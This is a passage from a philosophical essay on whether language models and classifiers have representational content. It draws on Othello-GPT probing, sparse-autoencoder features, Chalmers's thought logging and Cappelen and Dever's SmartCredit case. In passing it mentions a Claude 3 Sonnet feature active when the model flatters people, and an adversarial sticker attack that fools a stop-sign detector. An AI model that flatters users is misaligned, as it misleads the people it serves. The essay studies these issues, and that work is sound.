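where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z*, in bits, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than H(*Z* | *h*), so it sets a minimum for the information. If half the subjects are singular, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits.

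A probe tests only the first condition. The sound of a heart carries information about its valves, but the body makes no use of the sound. To test whether a model uses some information, researchers intervene by changing the model's activations while it runs and observing the effect on the output.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which a list of earlier moves doesn't include.

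Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. The model's vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the training data included no rules and no picture of a board. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

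They then trained a probe for each square to predict whether that square was black, white or empty. At the best layer the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes on the same layer of an untrained network.

For the intervention, they picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different colour for its disc. They then compared the *N* legal moves on the edited board with the model's top *N* predictions, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed as errors. The average was 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In a second set of cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. These cases are especially convincing because the training games could not have contained the position.

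*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the model to a bird whose calls nearly always name legal moves in someone's Othello game. The player then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. Finding the seeds is like probing the model, and swapping one seed and hearing the calls change is like intervening on it.

However, these probes were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board state on its own. This is less likely with a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, but Li and colleagues' linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time.

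Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, solved the problem by replacing the labels "black" and "white" with "mine", for discs belonging to the player about to move, and "yours", for the opponent's. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using black and white. A black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a fixed weighted sum that identifies "mine" can't also identify "black".

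The new labels also made intervention simpler. To flip a disc from "yours" to "mine", the researchers added a single vector to the activations *x* at each layer:

new *x* = *x* + α*v*,

where *v* is the probe's direction for "mine" on that square and α sets the size of the change. This gave an average of 0.10 errors, against 2.72 with no change. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc gave 0.02, against 2.73.

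The model doesn't use only the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, so the full board can't have been the source of those early predictions. But flipping discs late in the game still changed the model's moves as expected, with 0.112 errors against 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suspect the model has several mechanisms for finding legal moves.

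On the third condition, the comparison with an untrained network shows that training produced the board states. There is also good reason to think training kept them because they matched the board. When the moves in a game are chosen at random, the board determines which moves are legal and nothing makes one legal move more likely than another, so tracking the board is an effective way to reduce the loss. Copies of the model saved during training could provide more direct evidence by showing whether its predictions improved as its board states became more accurate.

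Even if all three conditions hold, the states may not be about anything outside the text. The 20 million games involved no physical discs, and the rules and the list of moves together determine every position. Butlin could therefore say that the model represents a complicated property of that list. This makes Othello-GPT better evidence that a text predictor can track a structure its text never describes than evidence that it can represent physical things.

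### Later tests

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models were asked for two moves in a row.

They also tested whether the models had learned similar things by looking for a mapping that would turn one model's activations into another's. They report matches of up to 99% accuracy, even without examples of which activations corresponded. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network or one kind of probe. But comparing models with each other doesn't by itself show that what they share is a representation of the board. The probes and interventions are still the main evidence for that.

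Probing a general language model is harder, because its text contains many clues to the answer. A probe that predicts where a city is might succeed partly because places called "San" something are more common in California than in Norway. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each probe's score with a floor, which is how well one could do from simple inputs alone, and a ceiling, which is how well one could do from everything the model receives:

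share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

In one test, Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies. A probe scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered 78% of the available range. On a different kind of data, the score fell to 0.40, but the floor was 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, so the probe recovered 82% of the range. The score fell because the data were less informative, not because the model's states were worse.

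Garg then re-examined four influential claims that language models represent geography, the Othello board, truth, and the demographics of their users. Some of the claims held up against a baseline that used only the text, but the text largely explained the results behind others. A high probe score on a large general model is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a property until someone has measured how well the wording alone predicts that property.

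### When a match between model and world matters

Some studies look for a structural correspondence between a model's states and part of the world, rather than for a single fact. In a structural correspondence, relations among the states mirror relations among the things they correspond to. For example, researchers found that Llama 2's activations for historical events fall roughly in date order along one direction.

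Iwan Williams argues in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that such matches are too easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by chance, mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy. A match can ground content only if processing in the system is sensitive to the internal relations. The system's success at some task must also depend on how well those relations match the things in question, which rules out the match with the asteroids.

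There is some evidence on the first test. Researchers found that a model answered "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland because one of its layers added a certain vector to its activations. Adding the same vector when the activations favoured "China" led to "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible answers without changing the output. This can't be the whole mechanism, but the result suggests that the model's processing is sensitive to some relations between vectors.

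The second test is harder for a model that deals only with text. The names of similar colours occur in similar sentences, so a model whose states mirror the similarities among colours may be exploiting only the states' match with the sentences, not their match with the colours. Which match matters depends on the model's task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is then still a success if the model's task is to predict what people write, but a failure if its task is to answer correctly.

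He uses a model's training to decide which task it has. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks preference tuning can reward answers for being true, though raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would still prefer "Warsaw".

Knowing that a model's only task is to predict text doesn't settle what its states represent. A pre-trained model might first find the real capital and then adjust its answer, for instance to imitate someone who is bad at geography. Williams suggests testing this by changing the model's activations in two ways. One change would bring them closer to the real pattern of countries and capitals, which pairs Australia with Canberra. The other would bring them closer to the pattern of which names occur together, which may pair Australia with Sydney. The change that improves the match the model exploits should affect its success more.

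In the closest existing experiment, from 2023, researchers pushed two models' activations away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that the researchers didn't test the rival match, between activations and word patterns. He also notes that they scored the models on true answers, although the models had only been pre-trained and the standard for pre-training is producing likely text. His proposed comparison would be more informative than another successful probe.

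### Harding's criteria

Harding gives the most detailed account of what experiments should show to establish that a model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property.

A successful probe meets the first criterion. The second is met if the output gets worse in the expected way when researchers reduce the information about the property and disturb other information as little as possible. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular should move both towards 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researchers have probably damaged something else.

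To test for misrepresentation, researchers correct a suspected error in a model's activations and check whether its output improves. Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because its activations mark "waltzes" as a verb. If changing them to mark a noun makes BERT more likely to accept the sentence, that supports the view that BERT had misrepresented the word. The Othello experiments replaced a correct board with a false one, so they are mainly evidence of use. Researchers could test for misrepresentation there by taking the model's rare illegal moves, looking for a wrong square in its internal board, correcting it, and checking whether the model then makes a legal move.

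*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third criterion, the misrepresentation test, and objects that tying representation to a particular task makes Harding's account less general. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the test redundant for its purposes, but adds other requirements, including that a model's belief-like states be coherent. Teleosemanticists have reason to keep the test, because a state with a function can fail to perform it, and correcting the failure is a good way to check what the function was.

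Harding's criteria leave out the training history. She stipulates the task to avoid settling whether models have content that doesn't depend on human interpretation. A state could therefore meet all three criteria for a task that played no part in the model's training. To use her tests as evidence for teleosemantics, researchers would have to apply them to the task that training rewarded.

### Labelling a feature

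Probes can find only what researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activations using a very large set of units, few of which are active at once. Researchers examine and label the units afterward, so they don't have to choose what to look for in advance. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, using up to 34 million units. One unit responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and when they amplified it, Claude constantly brought up the bridge.

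Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, is impressed by this but cautious about the units' labels. Just under half the units seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Other bridges could also activate the bridge unit. Another unit, labelled "sycophancy", was active when the model flattered people, but someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

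Chalmers observes that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. A researcher who labels a unit by what activates it roughly follows Neander's approach to the frog, while labeling it by its effects is closer to Millikan's approach. If the two methods produce different labels, researchers can't choose between them by collecting more data of the same kind, but they might be able to by applying a theory of content.

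Teleosemantics also gives a reason to distrust some effects as evidence of content. If a unit makes a model talk about bridges only when researchers amplify it far beyond its normal level, that effect can't explain why training kept the underlying pattern. To justify the label "Golden Gate Bridge" rather than "bridge" or "the words *Golden Gate*", a researcher should find cases where some but not all of the three are present, check what the unit does at normal levels, and ask which of the three made a difference to the model's success in training.

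Even a correct label gives only part of what a model represents. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing either *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. It also matters whether a model represents something as a fact or as a goal. A lending system might represent that banks often refuse loans to members of a certain group, or it might aim to refuse them. Chalmers therefore calls for propositional interpretability, which would explain a system in terms of its attitudes towards whole propositions. These could be attitudes such as belief and desire, or simpler counterparts that don't require a mind. His long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of these attitudes. An entry for a chess program might give its goal of winning and its 80% confidence in a particular move.

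Experiments on binding come closest to finding predication in a model. Chalmers describes work from 2024 in which one probe finds names in a model's activations, another finds countries, and a third finds which name and country the model has bound together. Given a short text, the probes can recover that Greg lives in Italy, not merely that the text mentions Greg and Italy. The Othello probes didn't recover bindings like this, since each square had a separate probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) observes that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure that the separate probes share.

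### Why causal history predicts little about activations

Causal-historical theories make few predictions about these experiments. If researchers erased everything in a model's activations that distinguished Peano from Gödel, but the model still wrote "Peano", the word could refer to Peano, as it does when Luke uses it. A chance duplicate of a trained model would give the same results in every probe and intervention, though its words would have no history.

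If Stone and Stojnić are right about names with the same spelling, a model that uses "Paris" for both the French and the Texan city should have a separate internal pattern for each. An experimenter could look for two patterns and swap them. But finding them would show only that the model keeps two uses of the name apart. To learn which city each pattern traces back to, she would have to look at the training texts, or retrain the model without the ones about Texas and see which pattern disappeared.

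Chalmers suggests two main ways to deal with the difficulty that externalism poses for thought logging. The log could include facts about the system's surroundings, or it could record only content that depends on the system's internal states, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". The second kind of log would often be enough to predict what a model will write next. But checking whether the model's sentence about water is true would still require knowing whether "water" refers to H₂O or XYZ.

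## One credit decision explained by three theories

SmartCredit, the imaginary network that scored Lucie's mortgage application, learned from labelled credit files and has never taken part in a conversation. Cappelen and Dever still think its verdict means that Lucie is high risk, and they explain each part of that meaning with a different theory. Training connects "high risk" with a property, much as a first naming connects "gold" with gold in Kripke's account. "Lucie" refers to the dominant source of the data the network received, as in Evans's account of names. The output's function makes it a judgement about Lucie.

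### Taking out what is peculiar to people

Kripke's account mentions speakers' intentions, Evans's mentions their beliefs, and teleosemantics began with evolved animals. Taken literally, these theories might imply that SmartCredit lacks content merely because it isn't a person or an animal. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, describe the strategy of their earlier book as building more abstract versions of such theories, without the details specific to humans. They ask what each human ingredient does and whether something else could do it. In a baptism, for example, pointing and intending connect a word to a thing, and something else might be able to connect them too.

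| Part of the verdict | Theory for people and animals | Version for SmartCredit |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | Someone names a sample and others pick up the word | Training on labelled files ties the output to a property |
| "Lucie" | The name refers to the dominant source of speakers' information | The name refers to the dominant source of the input data |
| Attributing one to the other | A state has the function of guiding behaviour | The output has the function of producing judgements that guide action |

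A theory of content can be too abstract. If a baptism required only contact between a mark and a thing, a muddy footprint would name the boot that made it. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a way to choose between abstractions, and they prefer the theory of content that gives interpreters the most knowledge. They adapt this rule from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who proposed interpreting people in whatever way credits them with the most knowledge. SmartCredit may not know anything, so Cappelen and Dever instead count what people can learn from its outputs.

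The rule gives a reason to prefer Kripke's theory of names to the description theory. Suppose someone believes only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and then hears, correctly, that Gödel was born in Brno. In Kripke's story, Schmidt actually produced the proof, so under the description theory the hearer's new belief would be about Schmidt's birthplace and would probably be false. If "Gödel" refers to Gödel, as Kripke holds, the hearer has learned where Gödel was born.

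Counting knowledge also works better than counting true outputs. If "high risk" meant "rated high risk by SmartCredit", every verdict would be true, but the bank would learn nothing about repayment. If it meant "will lose her job in March and default in June", a true verdict would be very informative, but the network can't reliably predict that much detail. "Likely to default" is informative, and the network can reliably predict it.

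Knowledge has content too, so the rule can't help explain where the most basic content comes from. This matters less for SmartCredit, since the bank's staff already have thoughts about borrowers. When applied to single signals, the rule also seems to imply that the rain-predicting frog's croak means *rain*. This problem is less serious when the rule is used to choose between whole theories of content, because the theory that gives people the most knowledge overall might require a history that the croak lacks. But the rule is then much harder to apply, since someone has to estimate how much people would learn if an entire theory were correct.

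### What "high risk" denotes

Before training, SmartCredit's output is a number unrelated to borrowing. Training on the assessors' labels connects it with a property, and Cappelen and Dever call this connection *anchoring*. The labelled files correspond to the samples in Kripke's account, and nobody needs to be able to define the property they share. An experienced assessor may recognise a risky borrower without being able to explain how.

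The assessors will have mislabelled some of the files, say 300 out of 10,000. If the mistakes are scattered, Kripke's treatment of fool's gold applies here too. The output denotes the property that almost all the files labelled "high risk" share, and a network that repeats one of the wrong labels has made an error.

The mistakes are harder to dismiss if they follow a pattern. Suppose all 300 files belong to nurses who work nights, and the assessors called them high risk although they repaid their loans as reliably as anyone. "High risk or a night nurse" then fits every label, so the disjunction problem returns. One solution is to treat the labels as words and not just as marks on samples. The assessors wrote "high risk", which already denoted a property in their language, so the 300 labels are false statements about the nurses. If training passes that denotation on, the network's verdicts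 about night nurses are false too. The knowledge rule supports this reading, because a verdict would be less useful to a bank that wants to know who will repay if the property also covered night nurses. But training then looks less like a baptism and more like borrowing a word.

Designers may also add files for people who don't exist, for instance when real examples of some kind of borrower are rare. An invented borrower has never repaid or defaulted, so she has no history that could make her label right or wrong. A few such files do little harm if thousands of real ones connect the output to risk. If every file were invented, the output could be connected to risk only through the inventors' ideas about risky borrowers, much as the name "Neptune" was first connected to a planet through Le Verrier's description.

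Those ideas could be badly wrong. Suppose the inventors believe that left-handed people never repay, and they label all and only the left-handed borrowers "high risk". SmartCredit is a very poor detector of high risk if its output inherits the meaning of the inventors' words, but a very good detector of left-handedness if its output denotes whatever the samples share. The knowledge rule seems to favour left-handedness, since that is the only thing anyone could reliably learn from the output. Here the rule conflicts with the solution that worked for the nurses, and intuitions about what the machine "really" means don't help much.

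### How the scoring rule matters

The labels aren't the only thing that shapes a network. Designers also choose a scoring rule, which determines how heavily training penalises each error. Suppose an applicant really is high risk and the network gives that outcome a probability of *p*. One common penalty, the Brier score, is

(1 − *p*)².

Another, the logarithmic score, is −log *p*. Cappelen and Dever use base-10 logarithms and compare the two at *p* = 0.01 and *p* = 0.001.

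| Probability given to the true outcome | Brier, one term | Brier, both classes | Logarithmic, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9801 | 1.9602 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.998001 | 1.996002 | 3 |

Their formula for the Brier score has one term, as above, but their figures, 1.9602 and 1.996002, come from a version that adds the squared errors for both classes. "Low risk" should have received 0 but received 1 − *p*, so the total is 2(1 − *p*)², twice the one-term figure. The factor of two doesn't change which network scores better, and the calculations below use the one-term version.

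Under either convention, lowering *p* from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the Brier penalty by less than 2% and the logarithmic penalty by 50%. The one-term Brier penalty cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Training with the logarithmic rule therefore pushes a network much harder to avoid being confidently wrong.

This could affect which property the output denotes. Suppose there are 100 high-risk applicants, and training could produce either of two networks, which do equally well on everyone else. Network X responds to missed payments. It gives a probability of 0.9 to 98 of the applicants, but only 0.001 to the other two, who have never missed a payment but work for a firm that is about to close. Network Y responds to a broader property, which includes having an insecure income, and gives all 100 a probability of 0.8. The total penalties are:

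- Brier: X = 98 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.998001 ≈ 2.98, and Y = 100 × 0.04 = 4.00.
- Logarithmic: X ≈ 98 × 0.0458 + 2 × 3 ≈ 10.48, and Y ≈ 100 × 0.0969 ≈ 9.69.

Given the same files and labels, the Brier rule favours X and the logarithmic rule favours Y. If the output denotes what training led the network to respond to, the choice of scoring rule changes what "high risk" denotes.

Someone who thinks the labels alone anchor the content will disagree, and say that X and Y both denote high risk and X is wrong about two people. The two rules also share an ideal, since a network free to assign any probability to each applicant would minimise its expected penalty under either rule by giving the true probability. The rules favour different networks only when a network can't get every case right and has to trade one kind of error for another. Real networks are always in that position to some extent, so the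 problem is genuine, but it seems more natural to say that the scoring rule affects how well a network detects high risk than what high risk is for that network.

### Which Lucie

Training can't determine whom the name "Lucie" refers to, because she is a new applicant whose file wasn't in the training data. Cappelen and Dever turn to Evans and to the idea of a mental file, a store of information that a person treats as being about a single thing. SmartCredit has no beliefs to store, but it receives a collection of data about each applicant. In their adaptation, the name attached to that collection refers to the dominant source of the data.

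The proposal works even when the output contains no name. If the output is "Applicant 40718 is high risk", no chain of speakers leads back from "40718" to a christening, but the income figures and bank statements still come from a particular person. The proposal also doesn't require the designers or the bank's staff to have that person in mind.

Mixed-up records are harder. Suppose a clerk mistypes an account number, so that Lucie's file contains her own name, address and date of birth but ten years of bank statements from another customer, Anna. Evans's theory depends on which information is most important, and an obvious way to measure that in a network is to delete the information and see how much the score changes. If deleting Lucie's details moves the score by 5 points and deleting Anna's statements moves it by 120, Anna is the dominant source. "Lucie is high risk" then refers to Anna,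 and is true if Anna is a bad risk.

Lucie, who has just lost a house because of the verdict, would object that the bank has a false statement about her on record, and a theory that traced the name on the form back to her would support that objection. The knowledge rule doesn't settle whether the verdict is about Anna or Lucie. Nobody at the bank knows that Anna's statements are in the file, so nobody will learn anything about Anna from the verdict, and anyone who takes it to be about Lucie will form a false belief. A defender of the dominant source could measure importance differently, perhaps by giving more weight to the details the bank uses to decide whose application to refuse. But that measure depends on what the bank does with the output, which makes it closer to a theory of function than to Evans's theory.

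### From two labels to a judgement

Neither anchoring nor a dominant source explains how SmartCredit can claim that Lucie is high risk. Some philosophers hold that predication is a thinker's act of attributing a property to a thing. If that act requires a mind like ours, SmartCredit may be unable to perform it.

Cappelen and Dever argue that predication depends on function. The output predicates high risk of Lucie because its function is to produce a judgement that she is high risk. Such judgements guide action, in this case a decision about a loan. A sheet of paper that merely lists "Lucie" and "high risk" has no such function.

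The function could come from the designers, who built SmartCredit to help with lending decisions. This is the simplest explanation, but it makes the network's judgements depend on what the designers had in mind.

Training is another candidate, since it kept the weights that produced good scores. But it rewarded agreement with the assessors' labels, and no loan depended on the network's output during training. Selection would probably have to operate at a higher level to give the output the function of guiding action. For example, a bank might try several networks and keep the one whose verdicts lead to the fewest bad loans.

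The output's function could also come from how it is used. A loan officer reads the verdict and refuses the application, and the bank keeps using SmartCredit because decisions like this have worked out well. But a company that sells expensive short-term credit might buy the same scores and make offers to the people the bank turns away. If the output's function were getting applications refused, the two companies' outputs would differ in content. Yet both companies take the output to mean that Lucie is high risk, so its function should be to produce that judgement, whatever the reader then does about it.

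Predicating is also different from asserting. "If Lucie is high risk, ask for a guarantor" attributes high risk to her without committing anyone to the claim that she is high risk. A network might produce hundreds of such attributions while comparing possible outcomes, but only its final verdict would have the function of getting someone to accept one.

### Mistakes and changes of meaning

A bank can sell another bank a copy of SmartCredit's weights without training the copy. Cappelen and Dever can treat copying as the counterpart of passing on a word. On this view, the copy's output denotes high risk because its weights descend from weights that training anchored, even though the copying software has no intention to preserve reference. This descent distinguishes the copy from a network that has the same weights by chance. It remains unclear how much the new owner can change the copy's use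 without changing what its output means. If an insurer starts using the copy to decide which drivers to charge more, it may be applying the old verdict for a new purpose, or it may be giving the output a new meaning, as the man with the aardvark did with "Napoleon".

Networks can also change while they are in use. Suppose a hospital installs a cancer detector that keeps learning from whether doctors order further tests. At first, 90 out of every 100 scans it flags show cancer. But doctors also often order tests for a harmless scar that looks alarming, and two years later 90 out of every 100 flagged scans show the scar. Either the detector now makes many mistakes about cancer, or its output has come to mean *scar* and the doctors are misreading it.

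Anchoring alone doesn't settle this, because the original training supports *cancer* while the more recent adjustments support *scar*, just as repeated encounters with the island eventually outweighed the old use of "Madagascar". The output's function is more helpful. As long as doctors take a flag to mean cancer and treat patients accordingly, its function is still to produce judgements about cancer, and it performs that function badly. If they noticed the change and began using the flag to find scars, we could reasonably say that its content had changed. That would resemble the Madagascar case, where sailors knew which island they were naming, but the doctors haven't noticed the change.

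A lending network can drift in a way that its owners like. Suppose one applicant wants to borrow $10,000 and has a 20% chance of defaulting, and another wants $500,000 and has a 3% chance. If a default loses the whole sum, the expected losses are

0.20 × $10,000 = $2,000 and 0.03 × $500,000 = $15,000.

A network that learns from the bank's profits may flag the second applicant and approve the first. This is a mistake if the output is about who is likely to default, but correct if it is about whose default would be costly. Cappelen and Dever discuss a costly-default detector of this kind, and the case shows why the bank's satisfaction can't be the test of whether the output is true. The bank is happy with the result, but if its letter to the second applicant says that she is unlikely to repay, the letter is false.

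### The output as mere evidence

Cappelen and Dever discuss an imaginary sceptic called Alfred, who thinks philosophers aren't needed here. One version of his view is that a network's output is only evidence and doesn't represent anything. Tree rings are evidence of a tree's age, and nobody asks what makes them refer to the tree. If most applicants with a score of 550 default, the bank can refuse Lucie without deciding whether the score is *about* her.

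The view is attractive because it explains, without any theory of content, why SmartCredit is useful. It is also hard to refute by citing the network's successes, since good evidence would lead to the same successes.

Cappelen and Dever's reply concerns failures, and their example is a stop sign. A few carefully placed stickers can make an image-recognition network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, although a human driver still sees a stop sign. We call this an adversarial attack and say that it fooled the network, which assumes that the network detects stop signs. But if none of the signs in its training images had stickers like these, its training fits both "stop sign" and "stop sign without such stickers". If the output means the second, the network classified the altered sign correctly. To say that the network made an error, we need a reason to attribute the first meaning rather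 than the second.

Their own account gives one. A baptism applies a word to things of the same kind as the samples, and a stop sign with stickers on it is still a stop sign, so the word applies to it too. The function of the output supports the same content, because drivers also need to know about signs with stickers.

The reply shows that we can't count errors without a standard, but Alfred can try to supply one. He can say that the carmaker wanted something that would respond to every stop sign, so a network that ignores some of them is poor evidence for the carmaker's purposes. Uneven tree rings may mislead a forester in the same way without being false. This answer works better for the carmaker than for Lucie, who wants to know whether the bank's computer produced a falsehood about her. Telling her that the score was poor evidence for someone else's purposes doesn't answer her question.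 Alfred would have to say that nothing false was produced until a loan officer believed the score. If software refuses the loan without an officer, he has to deny that anyone or anything made a false claim about Lucie.

### Reception and later work

Reviewers have treated Cappelen and Dever's book as a framework more than a finished theory. Nikhil Mahant, in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, says it contributes several high-level observations about how an account of AI content should proceed. He adds that it builds on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human sentences. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, emphasises the range of philosophical frameworks the book examines, from Kripke's work to a critique of current research on explainable AI. Paul Dicken's review in the *Los Angeles Review of Books*,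 as quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, calls it "a thought-provoking overview". Ostertag, who is sceptical of appeals to history, cites the chapter on "high risk" as an attempt to tell the natural history of a practice in a way that could include AI tools.

Cappelen and Dever have since made much stronger claims. In the 2024 paper, they thought that familiar AI systems probably had nothing like desires and only something analogous to beliefs. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from simple observations, for example that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France, and add assumptions about how mental capacities depend on one another, so that a system with some of them must have the rest. They say the argument doesn't presuppose functionalism, the view that mental states are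 defined by their causal roles. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the book an exception in the literature for defending AI mentality so broadly, and notes that it takes no position on consciousness.

*Going Whole Hog* also replies to people like Alfred that being a text predictor doesn't make a language model *just* a text predictor, any more than being a basketball player makes Michael Jordan just a basketball player. A sceptic could add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. Cappelen and Dever answer that nobody has shown this, and that if "everything" leaves out understanding and answering questions, the sceptic has assumed what was in dispute. They are right that "just a text predictor" doesn't follow from "text predictor", but refuting a bad argument against content doesn't establish content, so their case rests mostly on the observations. Someone who thinks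 that readers merely pretend a chatbot is speaking English will describe those observations differently.

Cappelen and Dever still seem interested in externalism alongside the new approach. Cappelen's page about his research, *Philosophy of AI*, lists a forthcoming paper with Dever called "A Hyper-Externalist Manifesto for LLMs".

### Contents that people don't have

In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever try to explain how SmartCredit's output could mean what the bank takes it to mean. In their paper on alien content, they consider whether an AI system's outputs could have contents that no human sentence expresses.

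Suppose people in some community are dying younger and nobody knows why. A data-mining system searches medical records, weather reports, crime statistics and traffic data, and flags some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. It may have found a disease that we could name, or a cause that doesn't fit our categories at all. In either case we would know that its output was a predicate, and could try to learn the predicate from examples. We might not know even that much about the output of a system that drew maps and kept redesigning its methods of drawing them. Output in English wouldn't guarantee familiar content either, because a system could use our words to express something else.

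If no human sentence has the same content, translation is impossible, but Cappelen and Dever think we might still communicate to some extent. One method, which they call bridging, is to match an alien content with a human one that is similar or overlaps with it. They model this on the relation between "ouch", which expresses pain, and "I am in pain", which reports it. The two differ in content, but someone who treated every "ouch" as a report would understand most of what mattered.

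The other method, integration, is to acquire the alien content ourselves. We could easily define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature makes the system's red light flash", but that only describes the content from outside. We would want "gloobish" to mean the very property the system has picked out, as Putnam's "elm" means elms even though he can't identify them. We may not be able to defer to a machine in this way, because deference may involve respect for someone who knows more, and a data-mining system may not know anything.

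The system's content might also have an alien source. Much of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Cappelen and Dever suggest that how the archive extracts and stores text might help determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white", though they offer this only as an illustration.

Once we allow such sources, it is hard to know where to stop. Someone could insist that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because a cluster of quartz crystals on its upper left side gives it that content. If we object that the rock has no intentions, conventions or history of use, they could reply that those are human requirements. Cappelen and Dever answer that creatures without banks or wages could have a recession if their bartering slowed down, but not just because they all needed haircuts, since haircuts have nothing to do with economic growth. Similarly, if content consists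 of truth conditions, whatever gives a thing content must be able to explain differences in truth conditions, and the position of the rock's crystals can't explain them.

This answer works well when we and the system share a notion of content, but less well for contents without truth conditions. Cappelen and Dever then ask what content is *for*, such as explaining actions and assessing whether they were rational, and whether anything in the machine does a similar job. If nothing does, they would ask what explanation and assessment are for, and so on. They see no fixed limit to how often this step can be repeated, and admit that we might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to some machines.

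This possibility matters in practice for Lucie because European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" behind certain automated decisions. If SmartCredit's output expressed a property of borrowers that no human word denotes, a letter describing her as "high risk" would misreport the decision, even if the network had made no mistake about her.

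## Whether incompatible theories can share the work

Cappelen and Dever explain the verdict "Lucie is high risk" with ideas from Kripke, Evans and teleosemantics. Philosophers usually defend one of these theories against the others. An explanation that needs two incompatible theories must be wrong somewhere. But theories are incompatible only if they give different answers to the same question, so a theory of how names refer and a theory of what a frog's brain cells represent could both be true.

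### Where the verdicts conflict

The table shows what causal-historical theories and teleosemantics imply about four cases. A base model is one that has had pre-training but no post-training.

| Case | Causal-historical verdict | Teleosemantic verdict | Same item and relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Peano" in a base model's output | The word refers to Peano if the model continues its history | The state behind the word may represent only which words follow which | No. One is about a word, the other about a state |
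| A tuned model's internal state | None, since speakers never passed the state on | It represents either the facts or the raters' beliefs | Yes, but both readings are teleosemantic |
| A chance duplicate of a trained model | Its words refer to nothing | Its states represent nothing | No, and the verdicts don't clash |
| "High risk" from a classifier trained on wrong labels | It denotes high risk, so the verdict is false | It represents what the assessors would say, so the verdict is true | Yes. The verdicts contradict each other |

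Only the last row contains a contradiction between the two families. Suppose SmartCredit, after training on the 300 wrongly labelled files of night nurses, calls a new night nurse "high risk". If the output inherits the denotation of the assessors' words, the verdict is false. But training kept the network's weights because they matched the assessors' labels. If that gives the output its function, it represents her as someone the assessors would call high risk, which is true. Both verdicts are about which property the same output attributes to the same nurse. (Either side could avoid the clash by changing its theory a little. For example, a teleosemanticist could look for the function in how the bank uses the output.)

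The first row would also become a contradiction if a word could refer only to what the state producing it represents. Someone who thinks meaningful words always express the speaker's concepts may accept a principle like this, but it has no support from the view that a word's history is enough to determine what it refers to.

Theories that consider only a system's current organisation disagree with both families about the duplicate. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a theory based solely on evolutionary history will be hard to apply to language models, which never evolved, and recommends Shea's more relaxed theory. But Shea's theory also implies that the duplicate begins without content.

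### Cappelen and Dever's defence

Cappelen and Dever anticipate the complaint about mixing theories. One section of their book is called "Why Teleofunctionalism and Not Kripke or Evans?" They reply partly that they don't endorse any of the theories they adapt. This means they don't hold inconsistent beliefs, but it doesn't show that the combination could be true. If Kripke's account of predicates and Evans's account of names couldn't both be right, adapting both would explain nothing about Lucie.

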